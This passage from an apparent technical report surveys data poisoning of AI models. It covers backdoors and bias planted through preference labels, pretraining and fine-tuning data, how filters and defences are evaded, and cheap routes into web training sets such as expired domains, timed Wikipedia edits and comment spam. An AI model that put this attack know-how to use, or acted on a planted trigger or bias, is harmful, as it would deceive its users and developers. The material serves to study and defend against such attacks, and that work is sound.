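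PoisonBench, a set of tests that Fu and colleagues published in 2024, covers two kinds of attack on preference data. One is meant to make a model mention a particular brand or politician, and the other to make it less helpful or more toxic when a trigger is present. Abbas and colleagues report that the effect had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, so a small increase in the share could change the model's answers disproportionately. The models often responded to variations of the trigger that had never appeared in training. This is a drawback for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, but it also means that a defender can't remove the backdoor by blocking one exact phrase.

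It matters a great deal which labels the annotator changes. Suppose that in 200 of 100,000 comparisons one answer recommends a certain brand, and that honest annotators prefer the other answer in 160 of them. In the scoring model that developers fit to such records, the gap between two scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that an annotator prefers one answer to the other. The best fit therefore puts the brand's answers 1.39 points behind, the logarithm of 160/40. If someone reverses 120 of the 160 labels, the brand wins 160 comparisons to 40 and its answers come out 1.39 points ahead. The attacker has changed 0.12% of the labels. The same number of reversals at random would be expected to hit the brand's comparisons about once every four attempts. (The calculation assumes that the scoring model treats answers about the brand as a group of their own.)

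Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, chose which labels to reverse more systematically. They trained scoring models of 1 and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 comparisons of safer and less safe answers. They used a second network to break down the scoring model's internal activity into features that a person can interpret, and picked out 32 that were clearly related to safety. They used these features to rank the comparisons by how strongly each one taught the model to prefer safe answers, then reversed the labels at the top of the list, a number they describe as small. The retrained models scored substantially worse on safety but almost as well as before on general conversation.

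A single annotator would struggle to do this because it requires access to the whole dataset and a model trained on it. A labelling firm or an employee of the developer could have both.

These results are hard to compare with those for pretraining. As Souly and colleagues point out, studies of the later training stages often report the share of poisoned data and not the number of poisoned examples, and had not varied the amount of clean data to find out which one matters. The experiments that do give numbers cover pretraining and fine-tuning on example answers:

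| Experiment | Training data | Poison that worked | Share | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Pretraining, 100 billion tokens | 1 million tokens | 0.001% | Gibberish, after fine-tuning |
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining, 260 billion tokens | 250 documents, 420,000 tokens | 0.00016% | Gibberish, before fine-tuning |
| Hu and colleagues | Pretraining, 100 billion tokens | 2,500 documents, about 500,000 tokens | 0.0005% | Harmful command on 1.4% of prompts, after fine-tuning |
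| Souly and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 1,000 to 100,000 examples | 50 to 90 examples | 9% to 0.05% | Switch to German |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Fine-tuning, 795 to 3,181 clean examples | About 1,000 examples | 24% to 56% | Hidden harmful command |

The shares range over more than five orders of magnitude, but the numbers of poisoned documents or examples, in the rows that give them, lie between 50 and 2,500. If preference data follow the same pattern, a dishonest annotator would need between dozens and a few thousand wrong labels, regardless of how many honest ones the developer collects. In a dataset of 102,000 comparisons, 1% is 1,020 labels, which an annotator who judges 50 pairs an hour would complete in about 20 hours.

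The annotator also has an easier route into the data. Anthropic argues that the main obstacle for attackers on pretraining is getting their text into a training set at all, not writing enough documents. A web page reaches the model only if a crawler copies it and the filters let it through, but the developer has already paid for the annotator's labels and will normally use them unless a reviewer objects.

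## Tests of methods for detecting and removing poisoned data

Developers who can afford to have people check their training data may still miss the poisoned examples. In a test that Han, Atefi and colleagues cite in *SAGE* (2026), 48 professional annotators inspected images from 16 attacks. They missed over 86% of the poisoned images that had altered pixels and correct labels, which is close to what guessing would give. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search, or to train models in ways that limit the harm.

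Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 183 papers on defences against backdoors. Nearly 60% of the defences inspect or repair a finished model, and about a third change the training procedure. Very few only clean the data before training, although that is the last point at which a developer can avoid paying for a spoiled run.

### Filtering examples before training

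The simplest filter measures how far each example lies from the average of its class and discards the furthest. Most filters compare features rather than raw pixels, because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. The defender trains a model on the suspect data, records the features it computes for each example, and searches each class for examples with unusual features.

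Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, looks for the direction in which the features of a class vary most. The defender subtracts the class average μ from each feature vector f, finds the direction v with the largest total of (v·(f − μ))², and deletes the examples that contribute most to that total. If a share ε of the class is poison and lies at a distance d from the rest, it raises the variance in that direction by

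ε(1 − ε)d²

Suppose the clean examples have a variance of 1 and the poison lies 5 units from their mean. Poison that makes up 10% of the class adds 2.25 to the variance, which stands out. At 1% it adds only 0.25, and a harmless difference, such as indoor versus outdoor photographs, may produce more variance than the poison. If so, the filter deletes unusual clean images.

Activation clustering splits the features of each class into two groups and flags the smaller one, assuming that poisoned examples form their own group. SPECTRE refines the spectral method. It estimates the average and spread of each class in a way that outliers can't easily distort, then rescales the features so that ordinary variation is equal in every direction, which makes poisoned examples easier to detect.

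None of these three methods needs trusted examples, but the defender has to decide how much to delete without knowing how much poison there is. Deep k-NN avoids this problem by deleting an example only if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. It relies on the other labels being right, so it is suitable for clean-label poisoning but not for labels from a dishonest firm.

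### Training that discounts suspect examples

A defender can also keep every example and multiply its loss by a weight, which is small if the example looks suspect. One way of setting the weights uses a trusted set. Let g be the gradient of one example's loss, meaning the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the weights of the network change, and let t be the average gradient on the trusted set. A small training step of size η on that example changes the trusted loss by about

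−η (g·t)

Let g be the gradient of the loss on a training example, and t the gradient of the loss on trusted data. If g·t is positive, learning from the example also improves the model on trusted data, so the example gets a larger weight. If g·t is negative, the example gets little or no weight. Meta-Weight-Net, which learns a rule for setting such weights, uses 100 clean examples.

Measuring how each training example changes the model's loss on trusted examples should work well against wrong labels that damage accuracy in general. Backdoors are harder to detect this way because the trusted examples don't contain the trigger, so a poisoned image that mainly teaches the model about its trigger barely changes that loss.

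EPIC doesn't need a trusted set. It groups examples by their gradients at intervals during training and drops those that are isolated from the rest. The certified voting methods also work during training, but they limit the influence of every example without trying to identify the bad ones.

### Inspecting and repairing a finished model

Neural Cleanse, from 2019, tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class c, the defender searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign class c to every clean image:

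minimise over m and p: Σ ℓ(f((1 − m)x + m·p), c) + λ·(size of m)

Here p is the pattern on the patch, m is how strongly the patch covers each pixel, and λ sets the penalty for a large patch. To make a model without a backdoor classify every road sign as a speed limit, the patch would have to cover much of the sign, but in a backdoored model a patch the size of the trigger is enough. If one class needs a far smaller patch than the others, the defender has probably found a backdoor. The method assumes that the defender has about 1,000 clean images and that the trigger is small enough to show up as a patch.

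Fine-pruning repairs a model without looking for the trigger. The defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the units that stay inactive, and retrains the remaining network. Gu and colleagues had found such units in their traffic-sign detector, and some of them responded only to the trigger. Other methods leave the model unchanged and screen inputs once it is in use.

For a language model, a trigger can be any phrase or even a topic, so there are far more possibilities to search. *ToxScreen* (2026) considers an auditor who has a language model's weights but neither its training data nor a clean model for comparison. It says nobody had yet studied defences for this situation. Backdooring greatly changed some of its models' scores on tests of truthfulness and made them easier to jailbreak. An auditor could look for these signs, although the poisoned Pythia model of Souly and colleagues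 scored almost the same as a clean one on seven other tests.

### The trusted clean set

Most defences outside the first group require data that the attacker has not touched. Abad and colleagues call a clean set a standard assumption in the field. The size varies a great deal, as the figures that Han and colleagues collected show:

| Method | When it acts | What the defender must have |
|---|---|---|
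| Spectral signatures, activation clustering | Before training | A model trained on the suspect data |
| Deep k-NN | Before training | Correct labels on the training set |
| De-Pois | Before training | 20% of the data verified, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10 |
| SAGE | Before training | 20 clean and 2 poisoned examples |
| Meta-Weight-Net | During training | 100 clean examples |
| EPIC | During training | Only the training data |
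| Neural Cleanse | After training | 1,000 clean examples |

The hundred trusted examples have to be clean. An earlier study that Han and colleagues describe tested five defences that rely on a trusted set and found that their performance collapsed when less than 1% of the set was poisoned. One detector did worse than random selection after a single poisoned image got into its set of 100.

If 1% of a public dataset is poisoned and a defender draws 100 examples at random, the chance of drawing at least one poisoned example is 63%. If annotators then check all 100 and replace any they reject, but miss 86% of the poisoned ones, the chance that the sample contains a poisoned example falls only to 58%. A defender can get a more trustworthy sample by photographing and labelling new images, at the usual cost of labelling. For a web-scale text collection, it isn't obvious what an equivalent trusted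 sample would be, because nobody can vouch for the intentions of the strangers who wrote the pages.

### Poison designed with the filter in mind

The defences so far look for traits that known attacks happen to have, so an attacker who knows the filter can avoid those traits. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang designed poison this way in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2022). Draganov, Dur and colleagues note in *Phantom Transfer* (2026) that it beat the defences on simple classification tasks.

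In principle, the attacker solves the same problem as Biggio and colleagues did for the most harmful training example, with one condition added:

maximise the model's error, subject to every poisoned example passing the filter

A filter that deletes every example more than a distance r from its class average limits how far each poisoned example can shift that average. An attacker can still get almost the largest shift the filter allows by placing all the poison just inside that distance, on the same side of the average. If the poison is a share ε of the examples that remain, it moves the average by about εr. With r at three standard deviations and a poison rate of 3%, the shift is about 0.09 standard deviations.

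An attacker can evade a filter that compares each example with its 20 nearest neighbours by placing 21 poisoned examples close together with the same label, so that each one matches its 20 neighbours. A clustering filter might flag such a tight group, so using both filters makes evasion harder. It also removes more clean data, because each filter wrongly flags some examples that the other would keep.

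Some poison passes filters without such tuning because it looks like ordinary data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes an attack meant to extract a company's private training data. One test mixed 100 poisoned question-and-answer pairs with 5,040 ordinary ones from a mathematics dataset, then screened them with three detectors of unusual text and a language model acting as a judge. Most configurations found none of the poison. The poisoned pairs were well written and on topic, so a reviewer judging quality had no reason to reject them.

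### What the usual tests leave out

Published results give little idea of how a defence would perform against a capable attacker on a large model. Abad and colleagues found that 73% of the defences in their review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, while only about 20% of papers used the full ImageNet benchmark. The most common test attacks were old ones with visible triggers and changed labels, starting with the BadNets attack of 2017. They counted 58% of papers as considering an attacker who knows the defence, which is inconsistent with their introduction's description of such tests as almost non-existent. About 5% of papers reported how long the defence takes to run.

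The choice of measurements can also make a defence look better than it is. A defence can lower the attack success rate by ruining the model, and this damage would show up as low accuracy on clean data. Most papers reported the attack success rate, but fewer than half reported accuracy on clean data.

Abad and colleagues then tested 15 defences themselves, on three image datasets and four kinds of network, against five attacks. The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing. On ImageNet, only one defence, Meta-Sift, stopped the attacks and left a usable model. Attacks succeeded at most 1% of the time, and accuracy on clean images was roughly 66% to 80%. The other defences failed to stop the backdoor, destroyed the model's accuracy or did not finish. Yet on CIFAR-100, which has smaller images and fewer classes, Meta-Sift left models with about 12% accuracy, even when the data was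 not poisoned. Two other defences kept accuracy near 80% in the same situation.

Spectral signatures did worse on CIFAR-100 as the amount of poison grew. The average attack success rate with this defence rose from 41% at a poison rate of 0.5% to 95% at a rate of 20%. One likely reason is that CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. At a rate of 20%, an attacker who relabels images to a single class adds 10,000 images to the 500 already there, so the honest images become the outliers.

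The researchers used each defence with its default settings, which they say probably understated how well several of them could work. A developer who tuned the settings would get better results, but would need an example of the attack to do so. The experiments covered only images, but they are still good evidence that a defence's results on one dataset don't carry over to another.

### Searching from two known poisons

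Han and colleagues note that an expert who examines data carefully enough to certify some of it as clean will sometimes find poisoned examples, and that most defences do not use them. Their method, SAGE, needs 22 verified images for CIFAR-10: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

Training a classifier on 22 images would be hopeless, so SAGE trains nothing on them. It uses a network that has learned from a different dataset, CIFAR-100, to place similar images close together. Each candidate image then gets an estimated probability of being poisoned, which is a weighted average over the verified images:

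ĝ = Σⱼ exp(τ·sⱼ)·gⱼ / Σⱼ exp(τ·sⱼ)

The similarity between the candidate and verified image j is sⱼ, which is 1 for identical features. The value of gⱼ is 1 if image j is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and τ determines how much more weight the closest images get. The defender deletes the candidate if ĝ is at least 0.5. Suppose τ is 13 and a candidate has a similarity of 0.6 to all 20 verified clean images. If its similarity to both verified poisoned images is 0.9, ĝ is 0.83 and the defender deletes it. At a similarity of 0.7, ĝ is only 0.27, so the defender keeps it.

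In tests on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, SAGE found at least 480 of them on average, whichever of three targeted clean-label attacks had produced them. It deleted between 769 and 995 images in all, so a third to a half of its deletions were mistakes. These are the results for a middling strength of Witches' Brew, the attack that did best against models trained from scratch in the common test of Schwarzschild and colleagues:

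| Defence | Images deleted | Poisoned images among them | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 5% | 87.9% |

The success rates come from 20 trials each, so 5% is a single success. Some odd results in the table also affect how much credit each defence deserves. EPIC deleted 40% of the dataset but removed only 60 poisoned images, while deleting 40% at random would have removed about 200. Deep k-NN left 461 of the 500 poisoned images in place, yet the attack failed in 18 of 20 trials. The attack may have depended mostly on a few of the images. But deleting 225 of 50,000 images shouldn't lower accuracy by almost five points, so the defended runs may have differed from the undefended ones in some other way. The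 counts of poisoned images found are the more trustworthy part of the result.

SAGE was less effective against four clean-label backdoors. These attacks succeeded on 90% to 94% of test images without a defence and on 13% to 46% with SAGE. Another defence, FLARE, had lower attack success rates than SAGE on all four, but its models classified only about half of clean images correctly.

Finding the two known poisoned images may be the hardest step. If 500 of 50,000 images are poisoned, an expert who never misses one has to examine about 200 images to find two, and someone who misses 86% of them has to examine about 1,400. The two images also have to resemble the rest of the poison. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could vary the poisoned images more, though each would then do less damage, but they did not test this. They also did not test what happens if a poisoned image gets into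 the set of 20 clean ones.

### Checking labels with a model that never saw them

Spectral signatures and related methods search for poisoned examples in the features of a model trained on the suspect data. Dey and Islam (2026) asked in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* how much the use of these features matters when the attacker, like a corrupt annotator, can change only labels.

An attack called FLIP plants a backdoor by changing only labels. The attacker first trains models on a conventionally backdoored copy of the data, which includes the trigger. The attacker then looks for labels that would make a model trained on the unaltered images follow nearly the same course during training, and flips the 1,500 labels that matter most, or 3% of CIFAR-10. The resulting model misclassified 99.7% of trucks as deer when the trigger was present, although no training image contained it,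 and lost about three points of accuracy on clean images.

Dey and Islam looked for the flipped labels by counting how many of each image's 20 nearest neighbours had a different label. They measured the check by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped example ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, where 0.5 is chance. For an attack that relabelled dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 on the poisoned model's features and 0.967 on features from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels.

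Dey and Islam also trained the same network on the correct labels, to test whether the poisoned model simply had poor features. The check then scored 0.995. The network could represent the difference between dogs and cats very well, but training on the wrong labels had moved its representations of the mislabelled dogs in among those of the cats.

A slightly different check worked best with the DINOv2 features. It averages the features of each class, leaving out the fifth of its members that fit worst, and tests whether an image fits another class better than its own. Catching 90% of the flipped labels in the truck attack meant deleting 69 correctly labelled images with this check, compared with 8,555 for SPECTRE and 11,145 for spectral signatures, which both search the poisoned model's features. After the model was retrained on the filtered data, the truck backdoor worked 0.2% of the time.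 The dog backdoor's success rate fell from 94.7% to 24.3%, still well above the 6.1% of triggered dogs that a model trained on clean labels mistakes for cats.

Not every filter should switch to outside features. Activation clustering looks for the group that the trigger creates, regardless of whether the labels fit the pictures. A model that has never learned the trigger has no such group, and with outside features the method's score within the target class dropped from 0.903 to 0.122 in the dog attack.

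Dey and Islam also found that better detection did not reliably produce a safer model. Confident learning, a standard way of finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC on the dog attack than their own check, 0.959 against 0.951. But when each method deleted 2,728 images, the backdoor still worked 67% of the time after confident learning and 26% after their check. AUROC measures how well a method ranks all 50,000 images, but each method deleted only about the top 5%. A developer choosing a filter should therefore retrain a model on the filtered data and test that model, which requires a training run for every candidate.

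The ranking of the checks changed again when the attacker knew the defence. Dey and Islam let an attacker choose label flips that the class-average check was likely to miss. That check found 1.4% of them, while the cruder neighbour count found 58.5%. Switching checks didn't clearly help the retrained model, however, because the differences in attack success were a couple of points, mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

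The tests covered only one dataset, one network and one working trigger. DINOv2 had also been trained on web pictures much like those in CIFAR-10, and might be far less useful on medical scans. The scheme replaces trusted labels with a trusted outside model, which someone else trained on data the defender hasn't seen.

### Bias that no single example reveals

An outside model helps when a wrong label contradicts the image, but some poisoned datasets contain no such contradictions. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Cloud and colleagues instructed a language model to be obsessed with cats, had it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tuned a second model on those numbers. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes answered cats, with similar enthusiasm, although its training examples never mentioned them. Cloud and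 colleagues called this subliminal learning.

The attack worked when both models came from the same original, but a Qwen model trained on data from GPT-4o picked up almost nothing. One explanation is that the numbers carry patterns that affect only models with the same starting weights. If so, an attacker would need to know which model the victim planned to fine-tune.

Draganov and colleagues removed this limitation by replacing the numbers with ordinary text. They took about 52,000 instructions from Alpaca, a public fine-tuning dataset, and had a "teacher" model answer them. They told the teacher to be concise and to love a target, which was Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the target, or in which another language model detected any fondness for it in three readings. The remaining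 answers were short, correct and dull, such as one from the teacher told to love the United Kingdom that describes an API as "a software intermediary".

They fine-tuned several "student" models on these answers and asked each one, in 50 different wordings, to name its favourite leader, religion and so on. Students trained on the biased answers often named the target, even when the teacher was Google's Gemma and the student was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, while students trained on a neutral teacher's answers almost never did.

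The attack was tested against ten data-level defences and a control that deleted 10% of the examples at random. The defences included word counts, activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and a language model acting as a judge. Even when the judge received a full description of the attack, including its target, it flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. But the word count and the judge both caught every poisoned example in a dataset with a conventional backdoor.

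In the most drastic defence, a different model rewrote every answer. The table shows how often the students named the target, in percent:

| Student | Target | Random deletion | Fully informed judge | Every answer rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| GPT-4.1 | Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| GPT-4.1 | United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |
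| GPT-4.1 Mini | Catholicism | 66 | 46 | 32 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Reagan | 78 | 68 | 24 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Stalin | 59 | 55 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | United Kingdom | 36 | 32 | 52 |

Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. That is fair for the judge but not for rewriting, which lowered the average from 58% to 36% and removed more than 60% of the effect in three of the eight cases. Another defence, a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which no real defender would have, brought the Stalin rate to zero but left the other three targets at 34% to 56%.

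The bias presumably survives rewriting because it lies partly in what the answers say. When asked to recommend a film, the Catholic-leaning teacher suggested *Silence*, which is about Jesuit missionaries, and a paraphrase would still recommend it. Open-ended prompts leave more room for such choices. In one experiment, a student trained on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than a fifth of the time for a student trained on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from pretraining, which would explain how the bias passes between unrelated models. They have not identified which features of the text carry it. They were also puzzled that openly biased text, which they produced by altering a model's internal activity, passed the bias on less effectively.

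In the default setup of Draganov and colleagues, the biased teacher wrote every training example. When they mixed in clean examples, success depended on the share of poisoned ones, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the backdoor attacks of Souly and colleagues, success depended instead on the number of poisoned examples. This difference fits the idea that clean data counteracts a planted opinion but not the response to a rare trigger. A labelling firm that has a model write all its answers, or the publisher of a popular fine-tuning dataset, could plant an opinion this way, but a stranger who contributes a few hundred examples to a large collection would probably achieve nothing.

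The strength of the effect is also hard to predict. Data from the same teacher made one student name Reagan 96% of the time and another 6%. The open models in the study learned through low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the original number effect to that technique, so it would be useful to know whether this attack works when all the weights are trained. A model that names a favourite also may not act on that loyalty. Draganov and colleagues thought the examples looked harmless, but they did not formally test whether human reviewers could spot a pattern.

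They also built a backdoored version, in which the student favoured Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan. Half of its 50,000 training examples were poisoned. Questioning the finished models worked quite well on the plain attack. A judge that read the answers to direct questions about preferences suspected a problem in every test of the biased models, and in 30% of tests of a clean one. Questioning worked much less well on the backdoored models, since an auditor has no particular reason to mention Reagan.

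### Filtering at the scale of pretraining

Pretraining data pose the opposite problem, with very little poison in a very large collection. Souly and colleagues trained their largest model on text equivalent to about 155 million documents, and 250 poisoned documents among them were enough to create a backdoor. A filter that caught 99% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones would flag about 247 poisoned documents and 155,000 clean ones.

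The developer could discard every flagged document. Two or three poisoned documents would remain, far fewer than the 100 that failed to plant the backdoor in any of the models. The developer would also lose a thousandth of the data, which would hardly matter unless the wrongly flagged documents were concentrated in one dialect or on one subject.

Having people review the flagged documents before deleting them would take more than 7,700 hours at three minutes each, nearly four years of full-time work for one person. Only one flagged document in about 630 would be poisoned, so a reviewer would see one roughly every 31 hours and would have to recognise it after hundreds of false alarms. Developers who want to use such a filter are therefore likely to delete the documents without reviewing them, and so never learn whether anyone attacked them.

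If a filter always catches 99% of poisoned documents, an attacker can still get 250 into the data by publishing 25,000. That takes a hundred times as much work, so the filter is still useful. But an attacker who can run the filter, or a similar one, will test each document before publishing it, and the 99% rate will no longer apply.

No filter is known to reach those rates against an attacker who adapts. The word count and the judge in the Phantom Transfer study caught every example of a conventional backdoor, but those examples contained an odd inserted word that made them easy to detect. SAGE caught at least 96% of the poison in three subtler attacks on small images, but it started from two known examples, and the attackers did not adapt to it. It also wrongly flagged between 0.5% and 1% of clean images. Even the lower rate would mean 775,000 false alarms among 155 million documents. Against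 Phantom Transfer, the judge that had no description of the attack flagged at most about 1% of the poisoned examples, and 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset.

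## Measurements of how planted text and images reach training sets

Someone who plants text or images on the web usually doesn't know which pages a developer will use for training. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found that two common ways of distributing a dataset let an attacker know in advance which web content the dataset will include.

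### Links that outlive their websites

Compilers of large image datasets often publish a list of links instead of the images, because the images take up hundreds of terabytes and redistributing them raises copyright and privacy problems. LAION-400M, for example, lists 408 million web addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it downloads the images from the original sites. The captions stay fixed, but whoever controls a site can change its images at any time, so a developer may train on a different picture from the one the compilers saw. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning.

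The easiest way to take over a website is to buy its domain name after the owner stops paying for it. The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets to find the ones that had expired. They then ranked the domains on sale by the number of images per dollar and calculated how much of each dataset someone could control for $1,000. In August 2022 the answer was between 0.02% and 0.79%. These are their figures for 2023, with three datasets that appeared after they first published the attack:

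| Dataset | Released | Entries (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $1,000 (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMC4-FF | 2023 | 375 | 0.14% | 0.01% |
| Falcon RefinedWeb | 2023 | 276 | 0.24% | 0.02% |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
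| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

An attacker can buy control of at least 200,000 images in LAION-400M for $1,000, or about 41,000 (0.01% of the dataset) for $60. Older lists are generally more exposed because more of their domains have lapsed, but new lists can be exposed too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000.

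The attack affects only people who download the images after the domain has changed hands. To count them, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each of the ten original datasets and logged the requests. They counted a download only if one IP address fetched at least 90% of a dataset's images on their domains, including some from all six, and requested little else. They recorded more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. Developers still build datasets by downloading images from lists of links. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) reports on downloads from DataComp, one such list, as of April 2026.

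The researchers did not poison any data. Their servers returned a "not found" error for every image request, so downloading programs skipped the image, as they would have if the domain had stayed offline. On each domain's home page, the researchers offered to return the domain to its former owner. They also warned the maintainers of every dataset.

### New pictures under old captions

A buyer of expired domains can't write the captions, unlike the attacker in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, but can choose domains whose images already have useful captions. For example, to make a model classify a certain picture as an apple, the attacker finds 1,000 images with captions that mention apples, all on cheap domains, and replaces each image with that picture.

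Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP-style model on it, aiming to make the model put ten pictures into ten chosen classes. It put six of them in the chosen class. In a second test, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe, and a filter for sexual content then flagged about nine of the ten. For each picture, they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset.

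The experiments with three million image-caption pairs had not shown whether such small attacks would work on a dataset the size of CLIP's. They evidently can with 1,000 images per target, the only number the researchers tried, so fewer might be enough. As in the earlier attack, the attack only had to make the model misclassify a picture it had seen in training.

The researchers also looked for signs that someone had already done this, by searching for domains where both the owner and the images had changed. They found one in Conceptual Captions, but it belonged to a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images on 4.2 million domains had changed by August 2022. The researchers found no attack there either, but the evidence is weaker because they inspected only a few thousand of those domains.

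### Checking downloads against a hash

The researchers proposed a standard defence, in which the compilers publish a cryptographic hash of each image. This is a short code that anyone can compute from the file and that changes if any part of the file changes. The downloading program recomputes the hash and discards the image if it doesn't match. LAION-400M, the three larger LAION sets in the table and both Conceptual datasets now come with hashes, and the researchers added an optional check to the most popular downloading program. The check stops split-view poisoning completely if the compilers computed the hash before the attacker changed the image.

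Checking images against their original hashes also rejects harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their hashes. Websites had resized, re-encoded or otherwise altered the rest. A developer who requires a match therefore loses 62% of the images still available. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small edits, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned image that passes this check.

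Publishing hashes also achieves nothing if nobody checks them. FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset, the researchers found only one that checked them. Hashes can also help find bad files, but only those that someone has already identified. According to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025), LAION removed 2,236 links from its largest dataset by comparing it with hashes of known illegal content. A newly made poisoned image would not match any of those hashes.

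The conference reviewers objected that the attack exposes no new weakness, because it works only where ordinary integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the previous decade, including three released after their warning. Their own table lists two small exceptions, but the reply is otherwise persuasive, because a well-known defence protects a dataset only if its users apply it.

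### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia forbids crawlers from copying its live site and instead publishes a snapshot of the whole encyclopedia twice a month, which developers use for training. Editors often undo vandalism within minutes, but a bad edit stays in the snapshot permanently if it is in place when the snapshot software copies the article. The software copies articles in a predictable order, and Carlini and colleagues could estimate when it would copy a given article to within about an hour. They call timing an edit for that moment frontrunning.

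Such an edit fails if it is made after the page is copied or if an editor reverts it before then. In 18 months of edit histories, about 32% of reversions took more than an hour. Without making any edits themselves, the researchers used these delays and the uncertainty in timing an edit to estimate that 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would get into a snapshot. For 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, and 22 of those editions were easier to poison than the English one.

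The 6.5% is the average chance that one well-timed edit succeeds, and making such an edit is much easier than corrupting 6.5% of the encyclopedia. To get 250 poisoned articles into one snapshot, an attacker would need about 3,800 edits in roughly a day, but Wikipedia limits the rate of editing and blocks abusive users. An attacker targeting a single article has a better chance because they can repeat the edit after each reversion.

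Wikipedia could copy articles in random order, which would make it harder to predict when each one will be copied. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles. Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted editors make during that time. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the delay would leave a fifth as many bad edits in the snapshot. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem.

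A waiting period doesn't help against edits that nobody wants to undo. *Small edits, large models* (2026) traces how advocates' Wikipedia edits influenced language models. The edits were factual, followed the site's rules and survived normal review. They would count as poisoning under this report's definition only if the advocates made them to change the models.

### Comments on other people's websites

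Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, the open training collection for the Olmo 3 language models. Most of the collection comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues estimated whether an attacker who owns none of those pages could reach the training data by posting comments on them automatically. They multiplied three probabilities:

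chance of inclusion = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

Graf and colleagues scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl to estimate how often a page has comments, and detected them on 3.4%. To avoid harming real sites, they simulated the attack on the saved pages by replacing existing comments with question-and-answer pairs of about 38 words. The program that extracts the main text from a page kept 71.9% of these pairs.

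The third probability is the chance that the page passes Dolma 3's filters. Rules about blocked addresses, length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages. An English filter kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the pages that were left. Multiplying these rates gives a probability of 5.5%.

At this rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages, most of which have no comments, to get 250 inclusions, the number of documents that was enough for the gibberish backdoor. An attacker who tried only pages with comments would have a 4% chance on each and would need about 6,300 pages, if every attempt to post succeeded.

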